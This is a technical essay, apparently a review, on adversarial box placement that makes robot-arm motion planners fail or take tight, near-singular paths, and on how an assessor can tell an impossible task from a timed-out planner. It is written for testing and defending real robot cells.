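If none of 500 attempts succeeds, the true success rate for that arrangement is probably below 0.6 percent. This is weak evidence about other arrangements. The greedy rule involves no chance, so unless Tang and colleagues rebuilt the heatmap for every run, all 500 runs in a setting faced the same boxes. The runs would then measure how much the planner's results vary by chance on one layout. The evidence for how well the attack works in general comes from three scenes, all with the same arm at a table. Broader tests are practical, since *MotionBenchMaker* comes with 40 ready-made datasets that cover five robots in eight environments.

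The results also lack a baseline success rate for each scene with no added boxes. The random placements can partly stand in for it. In the first scene, RRT's success rate barely fell between one random box and five, so it was probably not much higher with none. PRM* failed about a fifth of the time in that scene even with random boxes. Someone testing a real cell where the planner fails that often should find out why before adding adversarially placed obstacles.

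Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. A success rate of 85.1 percent is impossible with 500 runs, because it would require 425.5 successes. Tang and colleagues say they count each failure as five seconds of planning time. BKPIECE failed 23 percent of the time with one random box in the first scene, so its average should be at least 1.15 seconds, but they report 0.5. Some attempts may have ended early, perhaps because the planner rejected the request, or the averages may follow a different rule. In the third scene, BKPIECE reportedly needed 4.3 boxes to fall to 20 percent success but only 4.2 to fall to zero. These errors are too small to account for the contrast between zero and 73 percent or more, but they are a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

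The speed advantage depends on how often the heatmap can be reused. For a single task, the 1,251 seconds of preparation and 1.27 seconds to choose the boxes add up to slightly more than the 1,225 seconds that Wu and colleagues' attack needed. For 100 tasks, the heatmap method would take about 23 minutes, while Wu and colleagues' attack would take about 34 hours.

The heatmap depends partly on the scene, although Tang and colleagues say that it depends only on the robot and that an attacker can build it once and use it anywhere. Their method discards postures that hit objects in the scene and gives less weight to postures close to those objects, so a heatmap built at one table is only an approximation at another. It might be good enough, since much of the heat comes from the arm's shape, but they don't compare a reused heatmap with a fresh one. If each robot cell needs its own heatmap, the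 attack is still fast for many tasks in the same cell, but it loses much of its advantage for someone targeting many cells.

### Boxes on a real bench

Tang and colleagues tested the attack on a real arm, a Rokae xMatePro7, placing boxes at positions they computed from a depth camera's mesh of the workspace. The arm reached its goal with no boxes and could still reach it with one, but its planner consistently failed with three or five. They don't report how many attempts they made, so the test shows that the attack can work on a real arm but doesn't provide a success rate to compare with the simulation.

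They describe the result as closely matching the simulation, but the simulated planners still succeeded between 22 and 65 percent of the time with three boxes. The real bench may have left the arm less room. A camera can also make obstacles look larger than they are, and any bracket or stand it records becomes an obstacle too.

The test shows little about accidents because boxes in mid-air need something to hold them up. An assessor concerned about clutter should restrict the search to places where an object could end up, such as the table top, the edge of a fixture or the path of a hanging cable. Success rates will probably fall less, but the results will describe a problem that could occur in that cell.

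Both the simulated and the real scenes were static, and the attack chose the boxes for one known starting posture. In a working cell, the arm starts from a different posture after each job, and people move things around. *Multi Graph Search for High-Dimensional Robot Motion Planning* (2026), which compares planners rather than attacking them, repeats each problem ten times with small random changes to the start and the goal. The same method would be a simple check on an attack. If a blocked arm becomes free when its start moves by a degree or two, an adversary would have to be very precise, and the owner may be able to fix the problem by retrying from a slightly different posture.

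### Planners that optimise a path

Tang and colleagues tested no optimisation-based planner, which leaves out cuRobo and similar software. The nearest evidence comes from drones. Vemprala and Kapoor (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners*, used a moving robot as the obstacle and attacked two planners of this kind. They write the cost that such a planner minimises as

$$f(x, a) = w_d J_d(x) + w_c J_c(x, a),$$

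where $x$ describes the path and $a$ the positions of the obstacles. $J_d$ scores the motion itself, and $J_c$ its closeness to obstacles. Anyone who controls an obstacle can therefore reshape the function that the planner is trying to minimise.

An adversary can use this to make the function hard to minimise. Near its lowest point, the function may curve steeply in one direction and hardly at all in another, like a long valley with steep sides. The steep sides force the planner to take small steps, so it moves slowly along the valley floor. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Gradient descent, the simplest method, takes about 44 steps to reduce the error a hundredfold when $\kappa$ is 10, and about 4,600 when $\kappa$ is 1,000. The planners that Vemprala and Kapoor attacked use more advanced methods, but they also needed more steps under attack.

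The adversary does not need to know the cost function because it can watch how sharply the target turns in response to an obstacle. It treats a sharp turn as a sign that the planner is sensitive to obstacles in that position. Observing the target's movements is a third kind of access, between running the planner and ignoring it.

Vemprala and Kapoor include the baseline that Tang and colleagues lack. In a dense simulated environment, with 100 trials for each setting, the planners succeeded 84 to 98 percent of the time with no adversary and 10 to 16 percent with one. Penalizing closeness to obstacles more heavily raised success under attack to between 44 and 53 percent. When an obstacle moved in a random straight line, the target still reached its goal 90 percent of the time.

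Most of the failures were collisions with fixed obstacles in the map. The target had to keep moving at constant speed, so it could not stop and wait for a better plan. An arm can usually wait, and a final collision check would reject a bad path before the arm moved. The drone results are good evidence that an adversary can exploit this kind of planner, but an assessor can't use them to estimate how many fixed boxes would stop a factory arm.

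Optimisers can also fail on arms when there is no adversary. *DemoBridge* (2026) tested one on a simulated Franka arm in 50 cluttered scenes, and its paths collided in up to seven of them. Every scene had at least one collision-free path, because the researchers first generated a path, recorded the space that the arm swept through, and arranged the clutter to leave that path open.

### Running the test on a working cell

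The same construction would be a useful control for an obstacle attack. The assessor records a path that works, adds boxes outside the space the arm sweeps through, and checks whether the planner still finds a path. Because a path is known to exist, any failure must come from the planner or its time limit. Comparing these results with success rates in the empty scene, in scenes with random boxes, and in scenes with boxes chosen by the attack would separate the attack's effect from the planner's ordinary failures.

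Once a test has blocked the arm, the owner needs to know which objects caused the failure. Liu and Brandão (2024) developed software that identifies these objects and calculates how they would have to move for planning to succeed. One version uses evolutionary search and works with sampling-based planners, but it is slow. Another adjusts the path and the objects together and runs 4,000 times faster, with a slightly lower success rate. A cell owner could use the output to decide which fixture to move.

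Tang and colleagues suggest using their attack to find weaknesses, but they don't test any repair. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* does test one, for a different kind of attack that searches for object shapes a learned robot policy cannot handle. Retraining the policy on an individual shape improved its success on that shape by up to 60 percentage points, without making it worse on the original object. Classical planners such as RRT can't be retrained, so their owners have to change the layout, the time budget or the planner. They then have to run the attack again from the beginning, because the boxes chosen for the old layout may not be the worst ones for the new layout.

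## Telling an impossible task from a planner that ran out of time

When a sampling-based planner returns no path, either no collision-free path exists, or one exists and the planner did not find it within its time budget. The log usually looks the same in both cases. Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto (2025), in *An Incremental Sampling and Segmentation-Based Approach for Motion Planning Infeasibility*, warn that a timeout does not guarantee that a task is infeasible.

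An impossible task and a planner that ran out of time need different remedies. If no path exists, more time or another planner can't help, and somebody has to move an object, the goal or the robot. If a path exists but is hard to find, more time or a different planner may be enough, and rearranging the cell could be unnecessary. An attack that removes every path also works against every planner, while one that only slows the search may stop working after a software update.

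### How narrow passages slow the search

A narrow passage is a part of the configuration space that every path to the goal must go through, and where the arm can move only slightly without hitting something. Suppose each joint must stay within a particular tenth of its range. One random posture in 100 then lands in the passage if the arm has two joints, and one in 10 million if it has seven. Halving the passage's width in every direction makes a random posture 4 times less likely to land in it with two joints and 128 times less likely with seven.

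Shaw, Curtis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Practical Finite Sample Bounds for Motion Planning in TAMP*, put this into a theorem. A path has clearance $\delta$ if a ball of radius $\delta$ can slide along it through the configuration space, centred on the path, without touching the forbidden region. Let $d$ be the number of joints, and let $p$ be the share of the free space that a ball of radius $\delta/2$ fills. Unless the tester wants an extremely small chance of failure, a PRM planner that links all sufficiently close samples is very likely to find a path with that clearance after

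$$n \ge \frac{8d}{p}\log_2\frac{13}{p}$$

random samples. If every joint's range has length 1, almost every posture is free and the clearance is 0.1, the formula gives about 22,000 samples for two joints and about 480 billion for seven.

These are upper limits, and planners usually need far fewer samples. Even on planar problems, a refined version of the bound was 100 to 1,000 times too high, and it grew looser with more joints. The theorem requires samples to cover the whole free space, but a planner needs to find only one path. In one of Tang and colleagues' scenes, the estimated joint-space clearance of RRT's successful paths fell to a quarter of its previous value when the attack used three boxes instead of one. For seven joints, that would raise the bound more than 16,000-fold, but RRT still succeeded in almost a third of its attempts.

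Orthey and colleagues included six narrow-passage problems in their comparison, one of which required a seven-joint arm to move its hand inside a box. The two best planners solved three of the six almost every time. No planner got a ten-joint snake robot through a twisted pipe, and those failures alone don't show whether the robot could fit.

Some planners sample narrow places more heavily. *Passage-traversing optimal path planning with sampling-based algorithms* (2025) lists methods that sample near obstacles, and others that detect narrow passages and sample more often inside them. One detection method, the bridge test, picks two nearby postures that both collide and checks the posture halfway between them. If that posture is collision-free, it probably lies in a narrow passage. Such a planner can succeed where uniform sampling fails, so switching planners is a useful diagnostic test.

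### What repeated failures can show

A single valid path proves that a task is possible, but no number of failed attempts proves the opposite. Failures can only limit how high the success rate could be. If the true success rate is $p$ and attempts are independent, the chance of 500 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{500}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/500} \approx 0.006,$$

so zero successes in 500 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A quick approximation is three divided by the number of attempts. At 0.6 percent, a planner that kept making five-second attempts would need about 14 minutes on average to find a path. That is too slow for production, but it would mean the task is possible.

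Short tests leave much more uncertainty. After 20 failures, the planner's true success rate could still be about 14 percent, and at that rate five retries would find a path about half the time.

The limit also applies only to attempts of the same length. Thomas and colleagues modified three blocked scenes so that a path existed, then ran RRT-Connect, a version of RRT that grows one tree from the start and another from the goal. It took an average of about 3, 40 and 120 seconds to find a path in the three scenes. Most five-second attempts in the two harder scenes would probably have failed, and an assessor could have mistaken both tasks for impossible. Their laptop setup used a slow collision checker, so a faster implementation might have needed much less time.

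Many short attempts can all fail where one long search could succeed, because a planner builds up a tree or a roadmap as it runs and loses it on each restart. If the tree needs ten seconds to grow as far as the passage, every five-second attempt will fail. If the planner instead had the same chance of success in every second, however long it had been running, and took 120 seconds on average, about 20 of 500 five-second attempts would succeed. In that case, 500 failures would be strong evidence against a passage of that difficulty.

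It is therefore unclear whether the boxes in Tang and colleagues' five-box result closed every route or left one that takes more than five seconds to find. The planners failed in all 4,500 attempts across three scenes, which makes an easy path very unlikely. Tang and colleagues call the result complete occlusion, but they report neither longer searches nor infeasibility certificates.

### What retries can and cannot recover

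Retrying can help a lot when a planner's success rate is intermediate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. In the first scene with three boxes, five attempts would raise RRT's success rate from 31.8 to about 85 percent, PRM\*'s from 38.6 to about 91 percent, and BKPIECE's from 22.4 to about 72 percent.

These figures assume that the scene stays fixed and that each attempt uses fresh random numbers. Repeating an attempt with the same random seed can reproduce the failure. Pooling results from different layouts can also mislead. If the planner always solved 31.8 percent of layouts and never solved the rest, the average success rate would still be 31.8 percent, but retrying would not help. A tester should therefore measure the effect of retries separately for each layout.

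Planning time can show how close a planner is to its limit, but only for some planners. In the third scene with one random box, PRM\* succeeded in 98.4 percent of attempts but took an average of 4.87 seconds of the five allowed, while RRT averaged 0.45 seconds. PRM\* uses nearly all its time because it keeps improving a path after finding one. Its total time is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a tester should record when it finds its first path.

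Plotting the share of successful runs against time is more useful than reporting an average. Orthey and colleagues present their results this way, using 100 runs of each planner. If the curve is still rising at the deadline, more time will probably help. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the remaining runs could be stuck or could need much longer.

Some failures have neither cause. If the planner fails within milliseconds, it may have rejected the request because the start posture already touches an object in the scene model. In that case, correcting the model might help, but more time would not.

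### How to prove that no path exists

An infeasibility certificate is a closed surface in configuration space that lies entirely inside the forbidden region and separates the start from the goal. Joint limits can form part of the barrier. In the two-joint example with a post and a shoulder that cannot turn full circle, a line along the band of forbidden postures separates the start from the goal by cutting the map in two.

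Rath and colleagues give a short proof that such a surface rules out any collision-free path from start to goal. Call the surface $S$. The start and the goal lie on opposite sides of $S$, so any unbroken path between them has to cross it. Every posture on $S$ is forbidden, so no such path can be collision-free.

Finding the surface and checking all of it is difficult. A grid with ten-degree steps has about 1.7 million cells for four joints that each turn full circle, but about 78 billion for seven. Thomas and colleagues avoid checking every cell. They begin by treating the whole grid as free, then test random postures and mark those that collide. After each batch, they check whether the marked cells separate the start from the goal. They can also rule out many cells with one test, because if the second link hits an obstacle, the arm collides however the later joints move.

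Rath and colleagues trace the boundary of the forbidden region instead:

1. Draw a straight line through configuration space from the start to the goal, and find where it enters and leaves the forbidden region. If no path exists, the line has to cross a boundary that separates the two.
2. Follow the boundary outwards from those points through a mesh of small cells, keeping the mesh edges that run from free to forbidden postures.
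3. Cast a ray from the start and another from the goal, and count how often each one crosses the traced boundary. An odd count puts a posture inside a closed surface and an even count puts it outside, which shows whether the surface separates the two.

In *Scaling Motion Planning Infeasibility Proofs*, Li and Dantam (2024) train a classifier while a PRM planner searches for a path. The classifier learns a surface that separates the samples connected to the goal from all the others. The software divides this surface into small pieces and checks them for collisions. If any part is collision-free, the software gives those postures to the planner and trains the classifier again. The learned surface is only a guess, so the proof that no path exists depends on the collision checks.

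### What current methods can certify

The table shows average times for scenes in which the researchers believed no path existed. Their computers and scenes differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Arm | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|
| Rath and colleagues | Four joints | 3 to 7 seconds |
| Rath and colleagues | Five joints | 82 to 261 seconds |
| Li and Dantam | Five joints | 8 to 22 seconds |
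| Li and Dantam | Six joints | About 59 seconds |
| Thomas and colleagues | Four or five joints | 1 to 364 seconds |
| Thomas and colleagues | Six or seven joints, proof uses three | 5 to 46 seconds |

Rath and colleagues state in their abstract that the five-joint cases took under four minutes, but two of the three took slightly longer. With six joints, their software ran out of graphics memory. They report that their method is about twice as fast as Li and Dantam's 2023 method on five joints, but the 2024 version of that method, which runs on graphics processors, was faster than both on similar scenes, using a more powerful computer. Rath and Thomas (2026), in *Complete Motion Planning using Workspace-Fibered Decomposition for nR-Planar Manipulator*, describe demonstrations as limited to five joints, overlooking the six-joint results from 2024.

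Li and Dantam worked with all six joints, but Thomas and colleagues' results for six- and seven-joint arms depend on a shortcut. If the first three links alone cannot move from their start posture to their goal posture, adding more links cannot make the movement possible. Thomas and colleagues tested two scenes in which the third link caused the blockage, so they could ignore the later joints. They argue that early links often cause the blockage, but acknowledge that choosing the right smaller problem is still difficult. The shortcut cannot prove a task impossible when a box blocks only the forearm or the hand.

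The shortcut also has to compare postures of the same links. Rath and Thomas propose a similar early test for flat arms, which treats a task as impossible if the end of the second link cannot reach the hand's target position. As stated, the test wrongly rejects some possible tasks. Their three-link arm has links of length 1, 1 and 0.6, so its hand can reach a point 2.3 units away, but the end of its second link can reach only 2.0.

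### Why a certificate can be wrong

The mathematical proof is exact, but software works with an approximation of the forbidden region. Rath and colleagues show that a coarse mesh can close a narrow free gap, which makes the software report a possible task as impossible. In their demonstration, this happened at a mesh size of 0.3 but not at 0.1. They used 0.1 in all their robot tests and estimated the largest suitable size for each robot. For one five-joint robot the estimate was 0.101, which leaves almost no margin. They have not yet proved that the estimate guarantees a correct result.

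Thomas and colleagues suggest choosing the grid spacing so that, in one step, no part of the arm sweeps further than the thickness of an obstacle or the gap between two obstacles. But this rule ignores the thickness of the arm. If a link ten centimetres thick has to pass through a gap of 10.2 centimetres, it has two millimetres to spare, yet the rule allows steps of up to 10.2 centimetres. The grid could easily contain no free posture in the gap, and the method would then issue a false certificate. An adversary could create gaps like this by placing boxes.

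Engineers often make the robot or the obstacles slightly larger in the model to ensure that a planned path is safe. An infeasibility proof is reliable only if neither is larger in the model than in reality, because an oversized robot may fail to fit through a gap that the real one can use. Li and Dantam represent the robot with spheres, but describe them in one place as enclosing the robot and in another as fitting inside it. Only spheres inside the robot guarantee that a collision in the model is a collision in reality. The same problem affects a real cell if its scene model includes safety margins or if the camera makes objects look larger than they are.

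The tests themselves relied partly on timeouts, because Rath and colleagues and Thomas and colleagues both treated a task as impossible after a planner had failed to solve it for about 30 minutes. Rath and colleagues tested no other kind of robot task, so their results don't measure how often the method wrongly certifies a difficult but possible task as impossible. An assessor should try the method on several scenes with narrow but known paths before relying on it.

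Most of these methods also start from a single goal posture. An arm that can pick up a part in several ways has many goal postures, and proving that it cannot reach one of them does not rule out the others. To prove the whole task impossible, the assessor needs a surface around every posture the arm can reach from its starting posture, and must show that every acceptable goal posture lies outside that surface.

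Even without a proof, an estimate that the task is probably impossible may be good enough. One kind of planner rejects any sample too close to a point already in its roadmap. Orthey and colleagues explain that if this planner finds nothing new to add for a long time, it can estimate that the task is probably impossible. Shaw and colleagues suggest setting a minimum passage width that matches how accurately the robot can follow a path. If the planner finds nothing at that width, the task is probably impossible for that robot in practice, even if a narrower path exists.

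### Finding the objects responsible

A certificate is more useful if it also shows which objects to move. Rath and colleagues' software records the nearest obstacle at every point where the mesh crosses the boundary of the forbidden region. The records along the separating surface list the obstacles that form it. In their tests, the software identified a frame that kept an arm out and a table that prevented a robot underneath from reaching the space above.

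The list may contain more objects than need to be moved. In the two-joint example with two round obstacles, the list includes both, although removing either one reopens a path. Removing the listed obstacles may also expose another barrier behind them. Rath and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the analysis after each removal until a path exists, but this doesn't guarantee the smallest possible change. Li and Dantam's learned surface has no obstacle labels, so their faster method gives the owner less help in deciding what to move.

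### When an optimiser fails

An optimisation-based planner can fail in a third way, by getting stuck on a bad path when a good one exists. Vemprala and Kapoor illustrate this with a single obstacle on a flat map. For some obstacle positions, the cost function gave their gradient-based planner no clear direction to move the path, so it failed even though the robot could have gone around the obstacle. Running the same calculation for longer is unlikely to help, but starting from a different path may.

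A function of two variables shows how a high condition number slows an optimiser down:

$$f(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + \kappa y^2\right).$$

The cost is lowest at $x=y=0$. We can think of $y$ as moving the path towards or away from a nearby obstacle, which changes the cost steeply, and $x$ as shifting the path sideways, which changes the cost only gradually. Each gradient descent step of size $\eta$ replaces $x$ with $(1-\eta)x$ and $y$ with $(1-\eta\kappa)y$. If $\eta$ is larger than $2/\kappa$, $y$ overshoots further each time and the calculation diverges. The steep direction therefore limits the step size for both variables.

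Suppose the optimiser starts at $x=y=1$, uses $\eta=1/\kappa$ and stops after 100 steps. When $\kappa=10$, $x$ ends up at about 0.00003, very close to the correct value of 0. When $\kappa=1{,}000$, $x$ is still 0.90. The function has the same lowest point in both cases, but the second calculation stops long before reaching it. $\kappa$ is called the condition number, and a problem with a large $\kappa$ is ill-conditioned.

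Newton's method, which takes the curvature into account, would solve this example in one step for any value of $\kappa$. Real planners often approximate that method, but their cost functions are less regular. In one of Vemprala and Kapoor's trials with an adversary, the two drone planners took more steps in 40 and 30 percent of their replanning rounds than the largest number seen without an adversary. A planner with that number as its limit would have timed out in each of those rounds.

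Even so, the moving adversary that cut one planner's success rate from 98 to 10 percent did so by causing collisions with the map, which suggests that bad paths caused more failures than slow calculation did.

No one seems to have published a test of this attack on an arm planner, including planners that run on graphics processors. In 2026, Tang and colleagues knew of only one closely related attack on manipulation planning, by Wu and colleagues, which searches with RRT. cuRobo optimises many starting paths in parallel, which should make it less likely that they all get stuck in the same place. Running many paths in parallel may help less against ill-conditioning, because the same obstacle can distort the cost function near many of them.

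### When a slow search stops the cell

An adversary can make a planner fail at a possible task by slowing it until it runs out of time. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys latency attacks, which increase the time or energy a neural network needs to produce a result. The attacker finds a stage whose workload depends on the input and gives it an input that creates much more work. Obstacles chosen by an attacker can similarly increase the number of samples or optimisation steps a motion planner needs.

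How much harm slower planning does depends on the rest of the system. Gu and colleagues list factors including the slow stage's share of the total time, how much spare time there is, whether delays build up, and what the system does when a result is late. Suppose planning normally takes two seconds of a ten-second cycle and has a five-second budget. Doubling the planning time makes the cycle 20 percent longer, while tripling it exceeds the budget, so planning fails. If the arm can plan its next movement while still carrying out the last one, doubling the planning time may have no effect.

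The delay can also begin before planning starts. Gu and colleagues describe attacks that flood an object detector with false candidate objects, which slows the step that removes duplicates. If the cell allows five seconds from taking the picture to producing a path, a slow detector leaves less time for the planner. The assessor should record when each stage starts and finishes, so that an attack on the detector isn't mistaken for a difficult planning problem.

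### A procedure for a blocked planner

The assessor can begin with tests that take little compute and run more demanding ones only if the planner keeps failing. Finding a valid path at any stage shows that the task is possible in the scene model.

1. **Save the problem.** Record the scene model, start posture, goal, planner settings and random seed. Check that the start is free of collisions and that at least one acceptable goal posture is too.
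2. **Repeat the attempt.** Use a new random seed each time and leave the scene unchanged. If 59 attempts all fail, the success rate is probably below 5 percent. With a five-second budget, this takes about five minutes.
3. **Lengthen the budget.** Try several one-minute searches, then at least one of 30 minutes. Record the number of samples or collision checks as well as the time, because a faster computer does more work in the same five seconds.
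4. **Change the planner.** RRT-Connect is a reasonable choice, since it solved five of Orthey and colleagues' six manipulation problems every time. A planner that samples near obstacles may do better in a narrow passage. For an optimiser, try different starting paths and a higher limit on the number of steps.
5. **Certify the blockage or remove objects.** Certification is realistic for arms with up to five or six joints, and for larger arms if an early link causes the blockage. Otherwise, remove objects from the model one at a time, then in pairs, and run the planner again.

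If removing a box lets the planner succeed, the box contributed to the failure. This does not prove that the original task was impossible, because removing the box may only have widened a passage that was already open. Whether the task was impossible or the planner ran out of time matters to someone comparing planners or reporting a vulnerability, though it may not matter to a cell owner who can move the box.

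An infeasibility test can start before every search has failed. Thomas and colleagues describe running one alongside a planner and stopping both as soon as either finishes. If neither finishes, the assessor should report which planners found no path and how long they searched, and should not call the task impossible.

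## Measuring whether an attack pushes the arm into an unsafe posture

A planner under attack may still return a path, but one that passes very close to an obstacle or takes the arm near a singularity, where some small hand movements require the joints to move very fast. An assessor therefore has to measure the quality of the paths the planner still returns and know when a poor score indicates danger.

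### How joint speeds become hand speeds

The Jacobian is a matrix that converts joint speeds into hand speeds. If $\dot q$ lists the joint speeds and $\dot x$ the speed of the hand in each direction, then

$$\dot{x} = J(q)\,\dot{q}.$$

The Jacobian depends on the posture $q$, because the same turn of the elbow moves the hand differently when the arm is bent than when it is stretched out. At a singularity the Jacobian loses rank, so there is at least one direction in which no combination of joint speeds can move the hand.

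Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee (2026), in *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*, describe two common measures of how close an arm is to a singularity. Both use the singular values of the Jacobian, $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_m$, which give the hand speed the arm gets from a unit of joint speed in its easiest direction, its hardest direction and those between. Yoshikawa's manipulability index multiplies them together:

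$$w(q) = \sqrt{\det\left(J J^\top\right)} = \sigma_1 \sigma_2 \cdots \sigma_m.$$

The smallest singular value of the arm's Jacobian, $\sigma_{\min}$, falls to zero at a singularity. The condition number, $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, compares the easiest direction of motion with the hardest and grows without limit as the arm approaches a singularity.

A flat arm with two half-metre links shows what these numbers mean. Let $b$ be the elbow's bend, so that the arm is straight at $b = 0$. The hand is then $\cos(b/2)$ metres from the shoulder, and moving it directly outward at speed $v$ requires an elbow speed of

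$$\frac{v}{0.5\,\sin(b/2)}.$$

The table shows the result for a hand speed of 0.25 metres a second.

| Elbow bend | Manipulability | Condition number | Elbow speed (radians a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 degrees | 0.250 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 30 degrees | 0.125 | 9.4 | 1.9 |
| 10 degrees | 0.043 | 29 | 5.7 |
| 2 degrees | 0.009 | 143 | 29 |

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists a maximum elbow speed of 2.62 radians a second for the Franka Research 3 and 2.175 for the older Franka Emika Robot. With the higher limit, the two-link arm could no longer keep up once its elbow was within about 22 degrees of straight, which is the last two centimetres of its reach. The manufacturer's formula also lowers the limit as a joint approaches its end stop, so the elbow may straighten at only about 1.3 radians a second when the arm reaches full extension.

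Straightening the example arm affects the hand's motion in only one direction. When the arm is almost straight, turning the shoulder at 0.25 radians a second still moves the hand sideways at about 0.25 metres a second.

### When an awkward posture is dangerous

Low manipulability is not in itself a fault on a path planned in joint space, because such a path can pass near or through a singularity without exceeding any speed limit. The trajectory sets the joint speeds directly, so the elbow can pass through the straight position at one radian a second, while the hand moves outward very slowly at that point.

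A posture near a singularity can cause trouble when a different controller takes over and specifies how the hand must move. For example, an arm laying a bead of glue has to move its hand along a line at constant speed, and the controller may calculate joint speeds that the motors can't reach. According to Franka Robotics, its arms abort the motion if a hand command implies a joint speed above the limit, so the likely result is a stopped arm and a spoiled part. Without such a check, the arm may oscillate or stray from its path.

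Force control has a similar problem. *Post-Grasp Kinematic Repair for Robotic Insertion via Object-in-Gripper Reorientation* (2026) notes that robots often insert parts using force control or admittance control, which makes the hand yield to contact forces, and that both can become unreliable near a singularity. In the two-link arm, a force pushing the hand towards the shoulder has a lever arm of $0.5\sin(b/2)$ metres at the elbow. If the controller infers the force from the elbow's torque, a torque error of 1 newton-metre becomes a force error of about 3 newtons at a bend of 90 degrees and about 115 newtons at 2 degrees. With an error that large, an arm pressing a part into a fixture could push far harder than intended.

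The third case is a sudden dodge. *NEO* (2020), a method for controlling arms among moving obstacles, maximises manipulability because the direction the hand will next have to move is not known in advance. At a bend of 2 degrees, pulling the hand back at 0.25 metres a second takes the same 29 radians a second as pushing it out. In *SafePR*, Mohammad, Habich and colleagues (2025) warn that a robot's reaction to touching a person can itself drive the robot into a singularity, where it behaves uncontrollably and its controller commands high motor torques. They studied parallel robots, in which several legs hold one platform. These have a type of singularity that a single-chain arm lacks, so the warning is a reason to test an arm's reactions but not evidence of how arms behave.

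Low manipulability matters little in a robot cell that only follows joint-space plans, but it matters a great deal where the arm must insert parts or avoid people. Small clearance is a collision risk in both kinds of cell.

### What happened to the plans that survived

Tang and colleagues measured both margins in the simulated attacks described earlier. For each successful plan, they recorded the lowest manipulability along the path and estimated how far the joints were from a collision. The table gives the averages with three boxes, multiplied by 100, first for random positions and then for those from their attack.

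| Scene and planner | Manipulability, random / chosen | Clearance, random / chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1, RRT | 4.906 / 4.105 | 3.083 / 0.777 |
| 1, PRM* | 6.249 / 4.346 | 3.226 / 0.871 |
| 1, BKPIECE | 5.112 / 4.154 | 3.068 / 0.727 |
| 2, RRT | 4.667 / 4.740 | 3.613 / 1.162 |
| 2, PRM* | 6.016 / 5.718 | 3.031 / 1.943 |
| 2, BKPIECE | 4.379 / 4.067 | 2.221 / 1.144 |
| 3, RRT | 4.981 / 4.132 | 3.973 / 0.901 |
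| 3, PRM* | 6.780 / 5.246 | 4.593 / 0.878 |
| 3, BKPIECE | 5.138 / 4.353 | 3.814 / 0.942 |

Clearance fell in all nine settings, by 36 to 81 percent. Manipulability fell in eight, by 5 to 30 percent, and rose slightly for RRT in the second scene. With five boxes, the older attack by Wu and colleagues also reduced both measures compared with random placement, clearance by 31 to 67 percent and manipulability by 1 to 18 percent.

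This is strong evidence that chosen obstacles force the arm through tighter passages. If the joint distances are in radians, the average clearance for RRT in the first scene fell from about 1.8 degrees to less than half a degree. Turning a joint 70 centimetres from the hand by those angles moves the hand about 2.2 centimetres and 5 millimetres. A scene model accurate to one centimetre might be good enough for the larger clearance but not for the smaller one.

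The conversion to centimetres is rough. Cui, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Distance Fields for Heterogeneous Constraints in Robot Configuration Space*, found a median condition number of 17.8 across the joint range of a UR5e, a six-joint arm, so one centimetre of clearance can correspond to very different amounts of joint motion depending on the direction. An assessor should measure the gap in the workspace as well as in joint space. The estimate also probably overstates the clearance. Tang and colleagues call it a lower bound on the distance to collision, but their random search can miss the nearest collision and find a more distant one. They used the same search for both kinds of placement, so the comparison should still hold.

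The evidence for near-singular postures is weaker. Manipulability rose in two of the nine settings when the attack went from one chosen box to three, although Tang and colleagues describe a consistent fall as the attack adds boxes. One of the two was BKPIECE in the third scene, where manipulability rose from 4.082 to 4.353, yet they cite this case as an example of severely compromised kinematic margins.

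The remaining manipulability was also not especially low. The lowest average in the table for chosen positions is about 0.041, while Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee give 0.035 for a well-conditioned posture of the same arm model and 0.001 for a near-singular one. The comparison is approximate because the index depends on whether the Jacobian includes the hand's orientation, and their experiments track only the hand's position.

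The effect may be small partly because of how the attack weights postures. It scores a posture with manipulability $w$ as $w/(w + 0.01)$, so doubling $w$ from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the score by only 9 percent. The attack therefore gives little extra weight to blocking the most dexterous postures.

Averages can hide a few bad paths. If nine paths in ten had a minimum clearance of 0.045 and the tenth had 0.005, the average would still be 0.041. The averages also cover only the plans that succeeded. For RRT in the first scene, that was about 159 of 500 attempts with chosen boxes and 435 with random ones. A longer search might have found paths in the failed attempts, and these could well have been tighter, so the loss of clearance may be larger than the table shows. With five chosen boxes, no plan succeeded, so there is no clearance to measure.

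A 16 percent fall in manipulability also cannot be compared directly with a 75 percent fall in clearance, because they are different quantities. They can be put on one scale with a method from Cui and colleagues, who choose a limit for each hazard and measure how far the joints can move, in radians, before the arm crosses it. To make this fast enough for real-time use, they trained neural networks to estimate the distances, with average errors of 0.012 to 0.043 radians. Those errors are larger than the clearance of about 0.008 radians that RRT had left in the first scene. An assessor checking saved plans can use the slower direct calculation instead.

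A better test would report the worst few percent of paths as well as the average, and the smallest singular value as well as the manipulability index. It would also run the cell's own force controller or dodging routine from the worst point on each path, since an awkward posture would do harm there.

### Keeping the arm away from singularities

The simplest defence is to calculate the manipulability along each finished path, then reject the path and plan again if the manipulability falls too low. The drawback is extra planning. If the check rejected half of RRT's paths in the first scene with three chosen boxes, five independent attempts would produce at least one acceptable path about 58 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent without the check.

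A planner can also guide its search toward dexterous postures. *RMRRT* (2026) adds a term that steers an RRT planner's tree away from singularities. On a reaching task designed to be nearly singular, this raised the lowest manipulability from about 0.023 to 0.040. The paper presents this result as a proof of concept. *Just in time Informed Trees* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) balances manipulability against path length and also looks for a better goal posture that leaves the hand where it is. In a pouring task with two real arms, its planner kept the smallest singular values at 0.145 and 0.176, compared with 0.079 and 0.053 for the planner it extends. It succeeded in 70 percent of 30 trials, compared with 56.7 percent for the earlier planner, but it also had other improvements, including a check for collisions between the arms.

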